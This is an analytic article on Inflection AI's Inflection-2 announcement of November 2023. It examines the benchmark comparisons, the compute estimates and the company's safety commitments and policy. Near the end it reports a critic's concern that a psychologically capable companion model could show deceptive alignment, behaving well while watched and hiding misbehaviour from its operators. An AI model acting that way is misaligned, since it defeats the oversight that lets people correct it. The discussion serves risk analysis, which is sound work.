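# Inflection AI's Inflection-2 Announcement of November 2023 and Its Safety Claims

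## What did Inflection AI announce on 22 November 2023?

On 22 November 2023, Inflection AI, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, announced that it had finished training Inflection-2, a large language model (LLM) that it ranked second in the world. An LLM is a program that learns the patterns of written language from an enormous body of text and then produces text of its own. The company built Inflection-2 to run Pi, its conversational assistant. The announcement, Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023), is a short web page, mostly about computing power and test scores, with one paragraph on safety. The model was not available to the public that day, and the published scores came from an early version that Pi's users would never use.

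### The company and Pi

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in early 2022. Suleyman, the chief executive, had earlier co-founded DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Simonyan had been a researcher there and became Inflection's chief scientist. Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a venture capitalist, gave the company about a day a week. In May 2023 it had some 30 employees, according to Konrad, in *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*, an article for Forbes. (Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and a number of their staff in March 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported.)

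Inflection AI was well funded for its size. In June 2023 it announced a $1.3 billion funding round led by Microsoft, the chip-maker Nvidia, Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, bringing its total raised to $1.525 billion. With Nvidia and the cloud provider CoreWeave, the company was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s, Nvidia processors for training and running AI models. Inflection called it the largest AI cluster in the world, though most of it had not yet been built. The company reported having over 3,500 of the chips in place in its 27 June post, *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023).

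Inflection was also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that binds a company to a stated public purpose as well as to its owners' financial interests. In *An Inflection point*, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) described a legal duty to balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people affected by the company's work, and a purpose that included using AI to "improve human well-being and productivity". They called such corporations "a modest step in the right direction". The duty does not require a model to pass any test before release.

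Inflection released its first product, Pi (short for "personal intelligence"), to the public on 2 May 2023. The company described it as a "kind and supportive companion". People could talk to it for free on the web, in a phone app or through messaging services such as WhatsApp. Pi usually answered a query with a question, while other chatbots tended to list options. When Konrad tried a prompt in which an employee wanted to tell their boss they were leaving, Pi offered support and asked why they were leaving and whether they were sure.

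Inflection deliberately limited what Pi could do. In *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, Kahn (2023) quoted Suleyman on tasks Pi would not do, such as writing code, school essays and marketing strategies. Suleyman said that Pi was "more constrained and hopefully a little bit more safe as a result" because Inflection had not designed it for generality. Inflection trained Pi to keep its replies short, partly to make it less likely to say something creepy or inappropriate. Suleyman also said that the company had built defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules, and that Pi would point users to professional help if they seemed in danger of harming themselves or others.

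These limits did not make Pi reliable on facts. After Konrad's article appeared, two Forbes reporters asked Pi who he was, and it confused his biography with that of another journalist, John Carreyrou. Inflection also did not intend to keep Pi this limited. Suleyman told Kahn that in a later phase Pi would carry out tasks as a personal "Chief of Staff", and Konrad reported plans for it to take in a user's calendar, email and other documents. A more capable model was a step toward that expanded role, which is slightly at odds with the argument that Pi was safer because it did less.

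In November, Pi ran on Inflection-1, which Inflection AI had introduced on 22 June in *Inflection-1* (2023). The company planned to replace it with Inflection-2.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

Developers make an assistant like Pi in stages, which Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the first big stage, pre-training, the developer collects and cleans a vast body of text and has the model repeatedly predict how a passage continues. When the model guesses wrong, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. After weeks or months of this, the developer has a pre-trained model, also known as a base or foundation model. It can continue many kinds of text very well, but nobody has yet trained it to behave as an assistant. Given a question, it may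 answer or it may continue with more questions, because some texts, such as exam papers, are lists of questions.

Alignment training comes next, as part of what Bengio and colleagues call post-training. One common method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as conversations where the assistant replies well. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Much of what a user would recognise as Pi's character must come from this stage, including its tone, its refusals and how it responds to someone in distress. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window and a filter for harmful content, and deploy it, which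 means making it available for use.

Pre-training uses most of the computing power, which is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data (2026) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of the kind of number computers use for fractions. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations, which for Inflection-2 was about 10²⁵, a one followed by 25 zeros. Inflection used "compute class" to mean a group of models with roughly similar training compute, and it set the boundary itself. In June, it had defined Inflection-1's class as all models trained with no more compute than PaLM-540B, an older Google model.

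Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, usually as a single number. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers also use benchmarks to track progress and find weaknesses, and like them because they are fairly quick and cheap to run. The most important benchmark in Inflection's post was MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 categories, from high school to professional level.

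Benchmark scores often come with a number of "shots", the worked examples that the tester puts in the prompt before the real question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, defines zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot tests. In a zero-shot test the model gets only an instruction, in a one-shot test it also gets one solved example, and in a few-shot test it gets several. For a 5-shot MMLU score, the prompt contains five exam questions with answers, then a sixth without one. The model's weights do not change. The examples show it what sort of text should come next, which is why a developer can test a pre-trained model this way before training it to hold a conversation.

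### The post from top to bottom

Inflection's announcement came three weeks after the UK government gathered states, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI. *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* sets out that purpose, and the government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes Inflection. On Friday 17 November the board of OpenAI, the leading company in the field, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios reported in *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) that the deal for his return came late on Tuesday 21 November, the day before Inflection's post. Suleyman denied that he had brought the announcement forward. Training had ended only the week before, according to *Inflection AI unveils powerful chatbot model amidst OpenAI turmoil*, Hum Urdu's summary of an interview he gave to Forbes.

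Inflection AI ranked Inflection-2 above every other model trained with a similar amount of compute, and second among all language models, behind OpenAI's GPT-4. The company wrote that the model had more factual knowledge, much better reasoning and finer control over style than Inflection-1.

Inflection trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100 chips, less than a quarter of the 22,000 it was planning for. It used "fp8 mixed precision", doing part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster but less exact. Training took about 10²⁵ FLOPs, which put the model in the same compute class as PaLM 2 Large, then Google's flagship. Inflection said its model beat PaLM 2 Large on most standard benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, takes its figure for Inflection-2 from the post and estimates that GPT-4 used about twice as much.

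Inflection said Inflection-2 would "soon" run its product, Pi. The new model would be faster and cheaper to run than Inflection-1, despite being several times larger, because the company was moving Pi to newer chips and had improved the software that serves it. Inflection also planned to train even larger models on the full cluster. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder says his latest LLM Inflection-2 is the second best* added a timetable that is not in the post, with a model about ten times larger arriving in about six months.

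The three-sentence safety paragraph comes between these plans and the results. It cites the work of Inflection's safety team and the voluntary commitments the company made at the White House in July 2023. Inflection then thanks Nvidia, Microsoft and CoreWeave in one line.

Results fill most of the announcement's second half. Inflection compared its two models with Meta's LLaMA-2, xAI's Grok-1, Google's PaLM-2, Anthropic's Claude-2 and GPT-4 in four tables, which covered MMLU, a mixture of common-sense and science tests, factual questions, and mathematics and code. It put a dash where a rival had published no score. It was also fairly open about loose comparisons. For example, it noted that Claude-2's MMLU score, unlike the others, came from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company added that mathematics and code had not been an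 explicit focus of training.

Just above the tables, Inflection wrote that all the results came from the pre-trained model. It said the model would go through "a series of alignment steps" to become a helpful and safe personal AI before it reached Pi.

The post closes with a job advertisement under the line "Come run with us as we scale 100x from here!" The advertisement mentions safety as one of several kinds of work open to applicants, alongside training the models and designing products around them. Inflection did not specify what it would scale 100x, but if it meant training compute, the target was around 10²⁷ FLOPs. Suleyman also told Forbes that week that the field was "just at the very beginning of this scaling curve", a remark that Gizmodo's *Inflection AI Is Still Here* repeated.

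### The end of training, and no release

Inflection offered no download of Inflection-2 and no API for other developers, and it gave no date for switching Pi to the new model. Outsiders therefore could not check the scores themselves or see how the model behaved when someone tried to misuse it. Some of the press still treated the post as a product launch. Gizmodo wrote that Inflection had "launched a new model", and Hum Urdu called the model "freshly-released".

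The scores were also not measured on the future Pi. Alignment training changes a model's behaviour and can raise or lower its benchmark results, so even the headline numbers would not necessarily carry over. More importantly, a model can do very well on the exam questions and trivia in these benchmarks and still handle a lonely or frightened user badly. Inflection sold Pi as a supportive companion, so handling such users well mattered at least as much.

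Inflection had made the same distinction in June, when it wrote that the Inflection-1 results came from a foundation model without any fine-tuning or alignment, while Pi ran on a version that had gone through a "proprietary adaptation process". The company said it planned to give further details of its safety methods in future technical memos. In November it said that alignment steps would come, but it again did not describe the methods it would use, and it did not say what result would count as safe enough for Pi.

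## How well did the evidence support the capability claims?

Inflection AI's two main claims were that Inflection-2 beat every other model in its compute class and that, among all LLMs, only GPT-4 was more capable. The evidence supports the first claim fairly well if the class means only Google's PaLM 2 Large, but not if it includes GPT-4. The second claim was true on exam questions but not on mathematics or code, where rivals had already published higher scores.

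### The scores

The comparison relies mostly on five tests. MMLU is a collection of exam questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending for an everyday scene. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz, and GSM8k is a set of school arithmetic word problems. In HumanEval, the model writes short Python functions, which a program tests.

Two weeks after the announcement, Google reprinted most of Inflection-2's results in *Gemini* (2023), its report on the models that followed PaLM 2. The rivals' figures below come from that report, Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) and xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023). The Inflection-1 scores and PaLM 2 Large's HellaSwag score come from Inflection AI's June memo.

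| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | GSM8k | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 95.3 | – | 92.0 | 67.0 |
| Inflection-2 | 79.6 | 89.0 | above 86.1 | 81.4 | 44.5 |
| Claude 2 | 78.5 | – | – | 88.0 | 71.2 |
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.3 | 86.8 | 86.1 | 80.7 | – |
| Grok-1 | 73.0 | – | – | 62.9 | 63.2 |
| Inflection-1 | 72.7 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 62.9 | 35.4 |
| LLaMA-2 (70B) | 68.9 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 56.8 | 29.9 |

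All figures are percentages of correct answers, and a dash means these documents contain no score. The TriviaQA entry for Inflection-2 is based on Inflection's statement that the model beat PaLM 2 Large. LLaMA-2's HellaSwag score excludes questions that Meta found in the training data.

The evidence best supported the announcement's smaller claim that Inflection-2 was much more capable than Inflection-1. Inflection tested both models, mostly in the same format. Inflection-2 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 18 points higher on GSM8k. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 34.8, compared with 16.7 for Inflection-1.

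### Where the comparisons were uneven

Claude 2's MMLU score came from chain-of-thought prompting and Inflection-2's did not, which probably favoured Claude. In Google's tests, a more elaborate version of the method, which samples 32 chains of reasoning and looks for agreement, raised GPT-4's MMLU score from 86.4 to 87.3 and that of Gemini Ultra, Google's largest new model, from 83.7 to 90.0. Inflection-2's 1.1-point lead over Claude 2 may therefore understate the difference between them. But the lead is also small compared with the differences between published scores for Claude 2. Earlier in November, xAI had listed it at 75.0 on the same test, 3.5 points below the figure Google used.

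Inflection AI warned that Inflection-2's HellaSwag score of 89.0 was not directly comparable with GPT-4's 95.3, because OpenAI had used a "privately held secret holdout", a set of questions kept out of public view. This caveat was accurate but incomplete, and it softened an unfavorable comparison. Inflection left out the rest of OpenAI's sentence, which reported that GPT-4 scored 95.6 on the public validation questions, which OpenAI had deliberately kept out of training. Google lists Inflection-2's 89.0 as a score on those public questions, so the gap on the same questions was 6.6 points, slightly wider than the 6.3 points between the scores Inflection had cautioned readers about.

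Inflection-2's 2.2-point lead over PaLM 2 Large on HellaSwag may come partly from having more examples in the prompt. Inflection-2's 89.0 is a 10-shot score, while Inflection's June memo lists PaLM 2 Large's 86.8 as 1-shot (Google's later report labels it 10-shot). Inflection-1 gained 1.4 points from the extra examples, so they might account for more than half of the lead.

TriviaQA scores depend heavily on which set of questions the tester uses. Inflection-1 scored 73.6 on one set and 85.0 on another. Inflection handled this well by reporting Inflection-2's results on both.

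For code, Inflection compared its model with PaLM 2-S*, a smaller PaLM 2 that Google had tuned for programming. The tuning raised that model's score but its smaller size lowered it, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. It also gives little evidence of how Inflection-2 compares with PaLM 2 Large, for which Google had published no HumanEval score. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Grok-1 were more informative comparisons, and they scored roughly 19 to 27 points higher than Inflection-2. Even GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older and weaker model, had scored 48.1.

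Inflection relied on figures that rivals had published. This is normal practice and protects a developer from accusations of testing competitors badly, but it leaves gaps, which tended to help Inflection. Synthedia's *Inflection AI Announces Inflection-2 LLM with Significantly Improved Performance* pointed out that Inflection included Anthropic's model only for MMLU, although in July Anthropic had published higher scores than Inflection-2's on both GSM8k and HumanEval. Synthedia also found it odd that LLaMA-2 was missing from some of the tests, since anyone could download the model and run the tests.

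Benchmark scores can also mislead because the questions, or text very like them, can end up in a model's training data. Google trained its Gemini models for a hundred extra steps on website extracts corresponding to HellaSwag's training set, and Gemini Pro's score rose to 89.6, from 84.7 in the main results. OpenAI found that about a quarter of HumanEval overlapped with GPT-4's training data, though removing the overlap barely changed the score. It had also deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of GSM8k's training set, which inflates its score of 92.0 on that benchmark. xAI could not rule out leaks either, so it graded Grok-1 by hand on a Hungarian school exam published after it had collected its data. Inflection reported no check for leaked questions in November, so outsiders cannot tell whether they affected Inflection-2's scores.

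### What 10²⁵ FLOPs involved

The compute figure is easier to check. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed in fp8 as 3,958 trillion operations a second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a feature that exploits regular patterns of zeros in a network to double the rate. Without it, the chip peaks at about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a large cluster also spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Assuming that they achieve 35% of the peak:

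- 5,000 chips × 2×10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5×10¹⁸ operations a second
- 10²⁵ ÷ 3.5×10¹⁸ ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days

The answer is sensitive to the assumed utilisation. At 50% the run would take 23 days, and at 25% it would take 46.

The training time also depends on the number format. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, against 65,536 for a 16-bit one, so the chip rounds more coarsely, but it has less data to move and can do twice as many operations a second. In mixed precision, engineers keep the steps most sensitive to rounding in a larger format. A run entirely in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 66 days at the same utilisation, so the real figure probably lies between that and the 8-bit estimate. Inflection had over 3,500 H100s in June and finished training in mid-November, so a total of 10²⁵ operations is quite believable.

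The advertised next steps varied a lot in difficulty. A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs on all 22,000 chips would take about 75 days on the same assumptions, which fits the plan for a model ten times larger in about six months, if "larger" referred to compute. A run 100 times the size of Inflection-2's would take about 25 months on that cluster, so "100x from here" needed far more hardware than the company had announced. The first model that Epoch AI estimates used over 10²⁶ FLOPs was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch's table *Compute-intensive models* puts Grok-3 at about 4.6×10²⁶ FLOPs, on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which is less than half of what a 100x run would need.

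### Best in which class?

Comparing models within a compute class is reasonable, because if one developer spends ten times as much as another, a better score may be due more to the extra spending than to a better method. But a FLOP count is a rough measure of what went into training. It counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, and it doesn't reflect the quality of the data or how the developer divided the compute between a bigger model and more text.

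The larger problem is where to draw the line between compute classes. In June, Inflection AI had drawn it at the compute of PaLM-540B, making what it called "a reasonable guess" when a developer had not published its compute. It put GPT-4 and PaLM 2 Large above the line. Inflection-2 belongs there too, because Inflection placed it alongside PaLM 2 Large. Under the June definition, then, GPT-4 was the best model in Inflection-2's class by a wide margin.

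The November claim needs a narrower compute class that excludes GPT-4, and Inflection did not define one. OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch's estimate of 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP is close enough to Inflection-2's figure that the two models could reasonably belong to the same class. Inflection named only one model in the class, PaLM 2 Large, and gave no FLOP figure for it. Claude 2's class was unknown.

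A loose definition of "compute class" lets several companies claim the best model in their class at the same time. On 3 November, xAI announced that Grok-1 surpassed all other models in its compute class, including GPT-3.5 and Inflection-1. Grok-1 led Inflection-1 by 0.3 points on MMLU and tied with it on GSM8k.

The evidence is decent if the claim was only that Inflection-2 beat PaLM 2 Large for similar compute. Inflection-2 led by small margins on MMLU (1.3 points), GSM8k (0.7) and MATH (about 0.5). On the longer list of tests, Synthedia judged that the two models essentially matched on eight, with PaLM 2 slightly ahead on some. It considered near parity with Google a significant achievement for such a young company, which seems fair. The results would have supported a headline saying that Inflection-2 was about as good as PaLM 2 Large, perhaps slightly better.

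### Second in the world?

The ranking rests mainly on MMLU, where Inflection-2 came second among the models with published scores. It also came second to GPT-4 on HellaSwag, though few models had published scores on that test. It came third on GSM8k, behind GPT-4 and Claude 2, and fifth on HumanEval, behind Claude 2, GPT-4, Grok-1 and GPT-3.5. The Decoder wrote at the time that Inflection-2 fell well short of GPT-4 on coding and mathematics.

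In Inflection's defence, it stated openly that code and mathematics had not been an explicit focus, and a supportive companion rarely needs to write code. It was also testing a pre-trained model, while Claude 2 was a finished assistant, and later training might have narrowed the gap. The second point does not help much against GPT-4, because *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives 67.0 on HumanEval for GPT-4's pre-trained version. OpenAI also found that its alignment training hardly changed GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exams (73.7% before, 74.0% after), although individual exams moved by as much as 13 points. But Inflection called Inflection-2 the second most capable LLM without limiting this to knowledge or conversation, and on the published scores Claude 2 had at least as good a claim to that place.

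Anthropic released Claude 2.1 in the same week as Inflection's announcement, but this had little effect on the evidence for Inflection's capability claims. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* explains that Claude 2.1 was not a new base model. Anthropic had doubled the amount of text the model could take in, to about 150,000 words, and worked on its honesty. Inflection's benchmarks would not measure either change.

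Even on MMLU, Inflection-2 lost second place two weeks after Inflection's post. On 6 December, Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 on that test in the same 5-shot format, 4.1 points above Inflection-2. Ultra also reached 53.2 on MATH and, after further training, 74.4 on HumanEval. Inflection-2 kept a small lead on HellaSwag, 89.0 to 87.8, but this is weak evidence given Google's own experiment with that test. Epoch estimates that Ultra took about five times as much compute as Inflection-2, so its results have no bearing on comparisons within a narrow compute class.

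These numbers still came from the developer itself. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent test from the end of December, found the smaller Gemini Pro slightly less accurate than OpenAI's then-current GPT-3.5 Turbo on every English task it tested, whereas Google had reported that Pro outperformed GPT-3.5. Researchers could run that comparison because they had access to Gemini Pro, but they had no access to Inflection-2 when Inflection ranked it.

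### The claims for Inflection-2.5

Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (March 2024) introduced a successor to Inflection-2 and described the earlier model as the second best LLM "at the time". The company claimed that the new model achieved more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. It reported particular progress in coding and mathematics, the two areas where Inflection-2 had been weakest.

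Both percentages should be treated with caution. OpenAI had still not published GPT-4's compute, and Willison (2024) said in a blog note, *Inflection-2.5*, that he had not known the figure was public. If Inflection-2.5 took at least the 10²⁵ FLOPs of Inflection-2, the 40% implies at least 2.5×10²⁵ for GPT-4. That is near Epoch's estimate, so the ratio is plausible, but it depends on an estimate of GPT-4's compute and a figure for Inflection-2.5 that Inflection did not state.

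A model's average percentage of GPT-4's scores depends heavily on which tests are included. Inflection-2 averaged about 91% of GPT-4's score on MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8k, but adding HumanEval lowers the average to 85%. The measure also overstates the ability of weak models, since random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would yield 29% of GPT-4's score.

The Decoder's *AI startup Inflection's new LLM closes in on GPT-4* criticised the MMLU comparison in particular. Inflection-2.5 scored 85.5, close to GPT-4, but with a more complex prompting scheme than the standard 5-shot format. Inflection compared that result with Inflection-1's 5-shot score of 72.7, so some of the apparent progress came from the prompt. The Decoder noted that Inflection-2 had scored just under 80 in the standard format.

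In other respects the evidence was better than in November. Inflection tested the model that Pi users were getting, and included the Hungarian exam that xAI had used. It also found that nearly a quarter of the reasoning, mathematics and coding examples in MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, had wrong reference answers or flawed questions, and it published a corrected version. Some caution is warranted because the corrections brought its own model's result closer to what Inflection had expected, but others could check the corrections.

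Willison wrote that, if the claims held, Inflection-2.5 was one of four models in GPT-4's class, along with Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral Large, "up from zero contenders just a month ago". By that count, Inflection-2 had not been a close second to GPT-4. Leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than all of these. They often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more and have solved famous open problems in mathematics, while Inflection-2 got almost one in five school arithmetic problems wrong.

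## What did the post promise on safety, and what stood behind it?

Inflection AI's post gave no safety test results. It cited the company's White House commitments, but most of them did not apply to Inflection-2, given how Inflection itself ranked the model. The post did not mention the much more substantial frontier safety policy that Inflection had published three weeks earlier.

### The safety text, claim by claim

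Inflection AI wrote that its safety team "continues to ensure that these models are rigorously evaluated". The company named no test and reported no result, so outsiders could not tell what the team had done with Inflection-2. Training had ended only the week before, which left little time to test the finished model, though the team could have tested earlier versions during training. "These models" may have meant mainly Inflection-1, which was already running Pi.

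Inflection also claimed "best-in-class approaches to alignment". Outsiders could not check this because the company had not described the approaches. It is also unclear what Inflection was comparing them with. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a UK government press release from late October, acknowledged that the field had not yet established best practices for safety in frontier AI (the most capable general models).

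The claim to have been "the first to sign up" to the White House commitments has no support in the public record. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from Inflection, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI together, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree...* (2023). In its own statement that day, *The precautionary principle* (2023), Inflection called the other six companies its partners and did not claim to have gone first. Inflection may have been the first to agree in private talks, but the announcements don't show the order in which the companies signed. Even if Inflection did sign first, that would reveal very little about the safety of a model that finished training four months later.

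Inflection's stated support for "global alignment and governance mechanisms" was easier to confirm. It had publicly called for an International Panel on AI Safety, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and it took part in the UK's summit at Bletchley Park. These actions are decent evidence of its position on policy, but they don't show how it tested its models.

Inflection promised to take the alignment steps in the future, and press accounts of them differed. Voicebot's *Inflection AI Unveils ‘Second Most Capable LLM in the World’ Inflection-2* (2023) reported that the model would reach Pi after it "passes some extra safety and utility tests". Inflection had promised further training, not that the model would have to pass such tests, and a model can still be unsafe after training. Hum Urdu, relaying the Forbes interview with Suleyman, described the remaining work as matching Pi's tone and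 improving how the model absorbed information. On safety, The Decoder reported only that Inflection had signed the White House commitments.

### What the White House commitments covered

The seven companies made eight voluntary commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out:

1. Red-team models, using both staff and outside experts, for risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
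2. Share information about risks and safeguards with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders for finding and reporting vulnerabilities.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish reports on models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
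8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The sixth is the most relevant to a new model announcement. Under it, a company's report should include the safety evaluations it conducted, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Inflection's post includes capability scores but almost none of these items.

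But Inflection had not clearly broken the commitment, because the July text had a narrow scope. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of models a new one would have to surpass. Inflection ranked Inflection-2 behind GPT-4, so the model fell outside that scope. The limit applied to the commitments on red-teaming, protecting model weights, bounties for vulnerabilities, labelling AI-generated media and public reporting. Those on information sharing and general safety research still applied. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, drew attention to the scope clause three days after the announcement.

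In September the White House announced commitments from eight more companies (2023), including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. Its new text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the scope to cover any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced model to date. Inflection-2 would have met that test easily, since Inflection called it substantially more capable than Inflection-1. It is unclear whether the September wording bound the companies that had signed in July. Even if it did, the duties to red-team and report applied to public releases, so Inflection owed no report on 22 November but would have owed one when it put the model into Pi.

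Inflection AI had described its commitments more broadly than the White House text did. In its July statement, it summarised one of them as "Challenge and red-team everything", without limiting it to models beyond GPT-4. It also said that outside experts helped red-team its technologies, that it kept a public list of its product's known limitations, and that a paper on the safety of its systems was forthcoming. It seems fair to hold the company to its own version, particularly because it cited the commitments when announcing a model that the official text did not cover.

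The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments or to inform the public about progress, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which later scored the signatories on their public record. They also criticise the wording as too vague to determine what would count as compliance. A company could therefore cite the commitments in a product announcement without showing that it had done anything new.

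### The frontier safety policy

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas. Six companies did so on 27 October 2023. Inflection followed on 30 October with Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), and the government added it to the list in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The nine areas were:

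- responsible capability scaling, meaning how a company manages risk as its models grow more capable
- model evaluations and red-teaming
- controls on training data
- security, including the protection of model weights
- monitoring of misuse
- reporting and information sharing
- channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- research on the risks of AI
- identifiers for AI-generated material

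The policy is much more specific than the November post. Inflection wrote that the industry should replace "launch and iterate" with "iterate and launch", testing and correcting a model many times before releasing it to the public. A model had to pass internal evaluations and third-party red-teaming before any public launch. The internal standards included restrictions on harmful information, hateful or discriminatory behaviour and explicit content.

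This amounts to a release condition that would have applied to Inflection-2. But Inflection did not publish the tests or the pass marks, so an outsider could not have told whether a model had passed.

The safety team's independence is hard to assess. According to Inflection, the team did not answer to product or technical staff and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. This is a good arrangement if it works as described, because a product team has an interest in launching on time. But the company did not say who could overrule the safety team or give an example of a launch the team had stopped.

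Inflection used outside experts as well as its own staff for red-teaming. It had worked with mental health professionals on sensitive or difficult conversations, which seems right for a product that people might turn to in distress. It had also looked into whether its models posed a biosecurity risk and was expanding this work to chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. The policy included no findings from this red-teaming or risk research.

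After launch, the safety team monitored Pi around the clock. Automatic "tripwires" alerted staff on call to unusual behaviour, such as a systematic effort to get around the model's safety rules, and the team could then block the user. Inflection was also experimenting with language models to spot misuse. All this was possible because Pi ran as a service under Inflection's control, and a company that lets people download a model loses most of that ability.

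Several of the undertakings were specific enough for outsiders to check later:

- **A technical safety paper.** Inflection called this its "next milestone" in reporting, without a date.
- **Safety documentation.** The company was setting up a process to publish suitable documentation with each new model it released.
- **A public bug bounty.** Inflection was already running a closed pilot in which invited researchers reported security flaws and weaknesses in the model. It intended to open the programme more widely before the end of 2023.
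- **Research on companion AI.** An internal team was to study the psychological and social opportunities and risks of personal AI, and Inflection planned to release the research "as we enter 2024".

Unlike the White House text, the promise of safety documentation had no exemption for models weaker than GPT-4. It depended only on release, so it should have applied as soon as Inflection-2 reached the public. The safety paper was already slightly overdue by then. Inflection had promised more detail on its safety methods in June, a "forthcoming" paper in July, and a similar paper in October. In November it announced a new model without one.

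### Scaling without thresholds

Inflection promised to scale up its models in phases while "rigorously checking that it is safe at each step". It didn't define a step or say what result would make it stop. The UK government had suggested a stricter approach, in which developers state in advance what level of dangerous capability would make them slow down or pause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, defined such levels and tied them to safeguards the company had to have in place before going further.

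Inflection planned to release a model about ten times larger in about six months, which makes the lack of thresholds more important. Training alone would probably take more than two of those months, and alignment and testing would follow, so Inflection would have had to start the run fairly soon. It might still have had time to check Inflection-2 first, but it did not announce such a check or make the next run conditional on one.

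Inflection could reply that training a model in private is much less risky than releasing it, and that its safety team still had to approve every launch. This is a reasonable argument for the models of 2023, since most of the harm they could do required users. But it doesn't fully answer the concern, because a model can leak before launch, and Inflection's own policy warned that malicious actors could easily repurpose a leaked model. The safety team's stated powers covered launches and features, and Inflection did not say that the team could stop a training run.

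### How outsiders read the policies

The two best-known reviews of the companies' policies did not assess Inflection's, which arrived too late. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, 15 researchers led by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the other six companies, giving each up to two points on each of 42 practices that the government had recommended. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

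Inflection would probably have lost points in some of the same areas. Of the six companies, only Anthropic had published a responsible scaling policy, and DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost points mainly because they lacked one. None of the six invited outsiders to examine their training data. Inflection's legal team and chief executive reviewed its data, but the policy mentions no outside scrutiny. Inflection might have done better on reporting because it explicitly supported model cards, which are short documents on a model's tests and limits. Amazon lost points partly for not mentioning them.

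The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took a much harsher view. The Berkeley, California, research group considers developing AI smarter than humans unacceptably dangerous. MIRI's Nate Soares ranked Anthropic's policy first and Meta's last, and judged none of the six minimally adequate. Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, rated OpenAI's about level with Anthropic's. He doubted that reviewers could learn much from such documents alone, because a company that avoids an obviously bad answer leaves them little to evaluate. He thought a serious assessment would have to examine companies' track records. MIRI left out Inflection, noting that it was a late addition.

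Gray later commented on Inflection's policy. He thought the company said the right things about red-teaming and security but did not engage with the risks specific to its plan, an AI that would be people's adviser, companion and coach. In his view, a system that reasons about human psychology and how to change people's minds could be used for good or bad purposes and might be unusually good at evading oversight. He particularly worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while watched so that it can pursue other aims later. He found no research on these risks in Inflection's policy and thought such AI probably shouldn't be built until much later.

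One reply was that a companion model would not obviously understand people better than any other model trained on vast numbers of books. Another was that all the companies at the summit were heavily invested in psychological AI. Gray answered that he mostly worried that a model with a better grasp of other minds would be better at hiding its misbehaviour from its operators.

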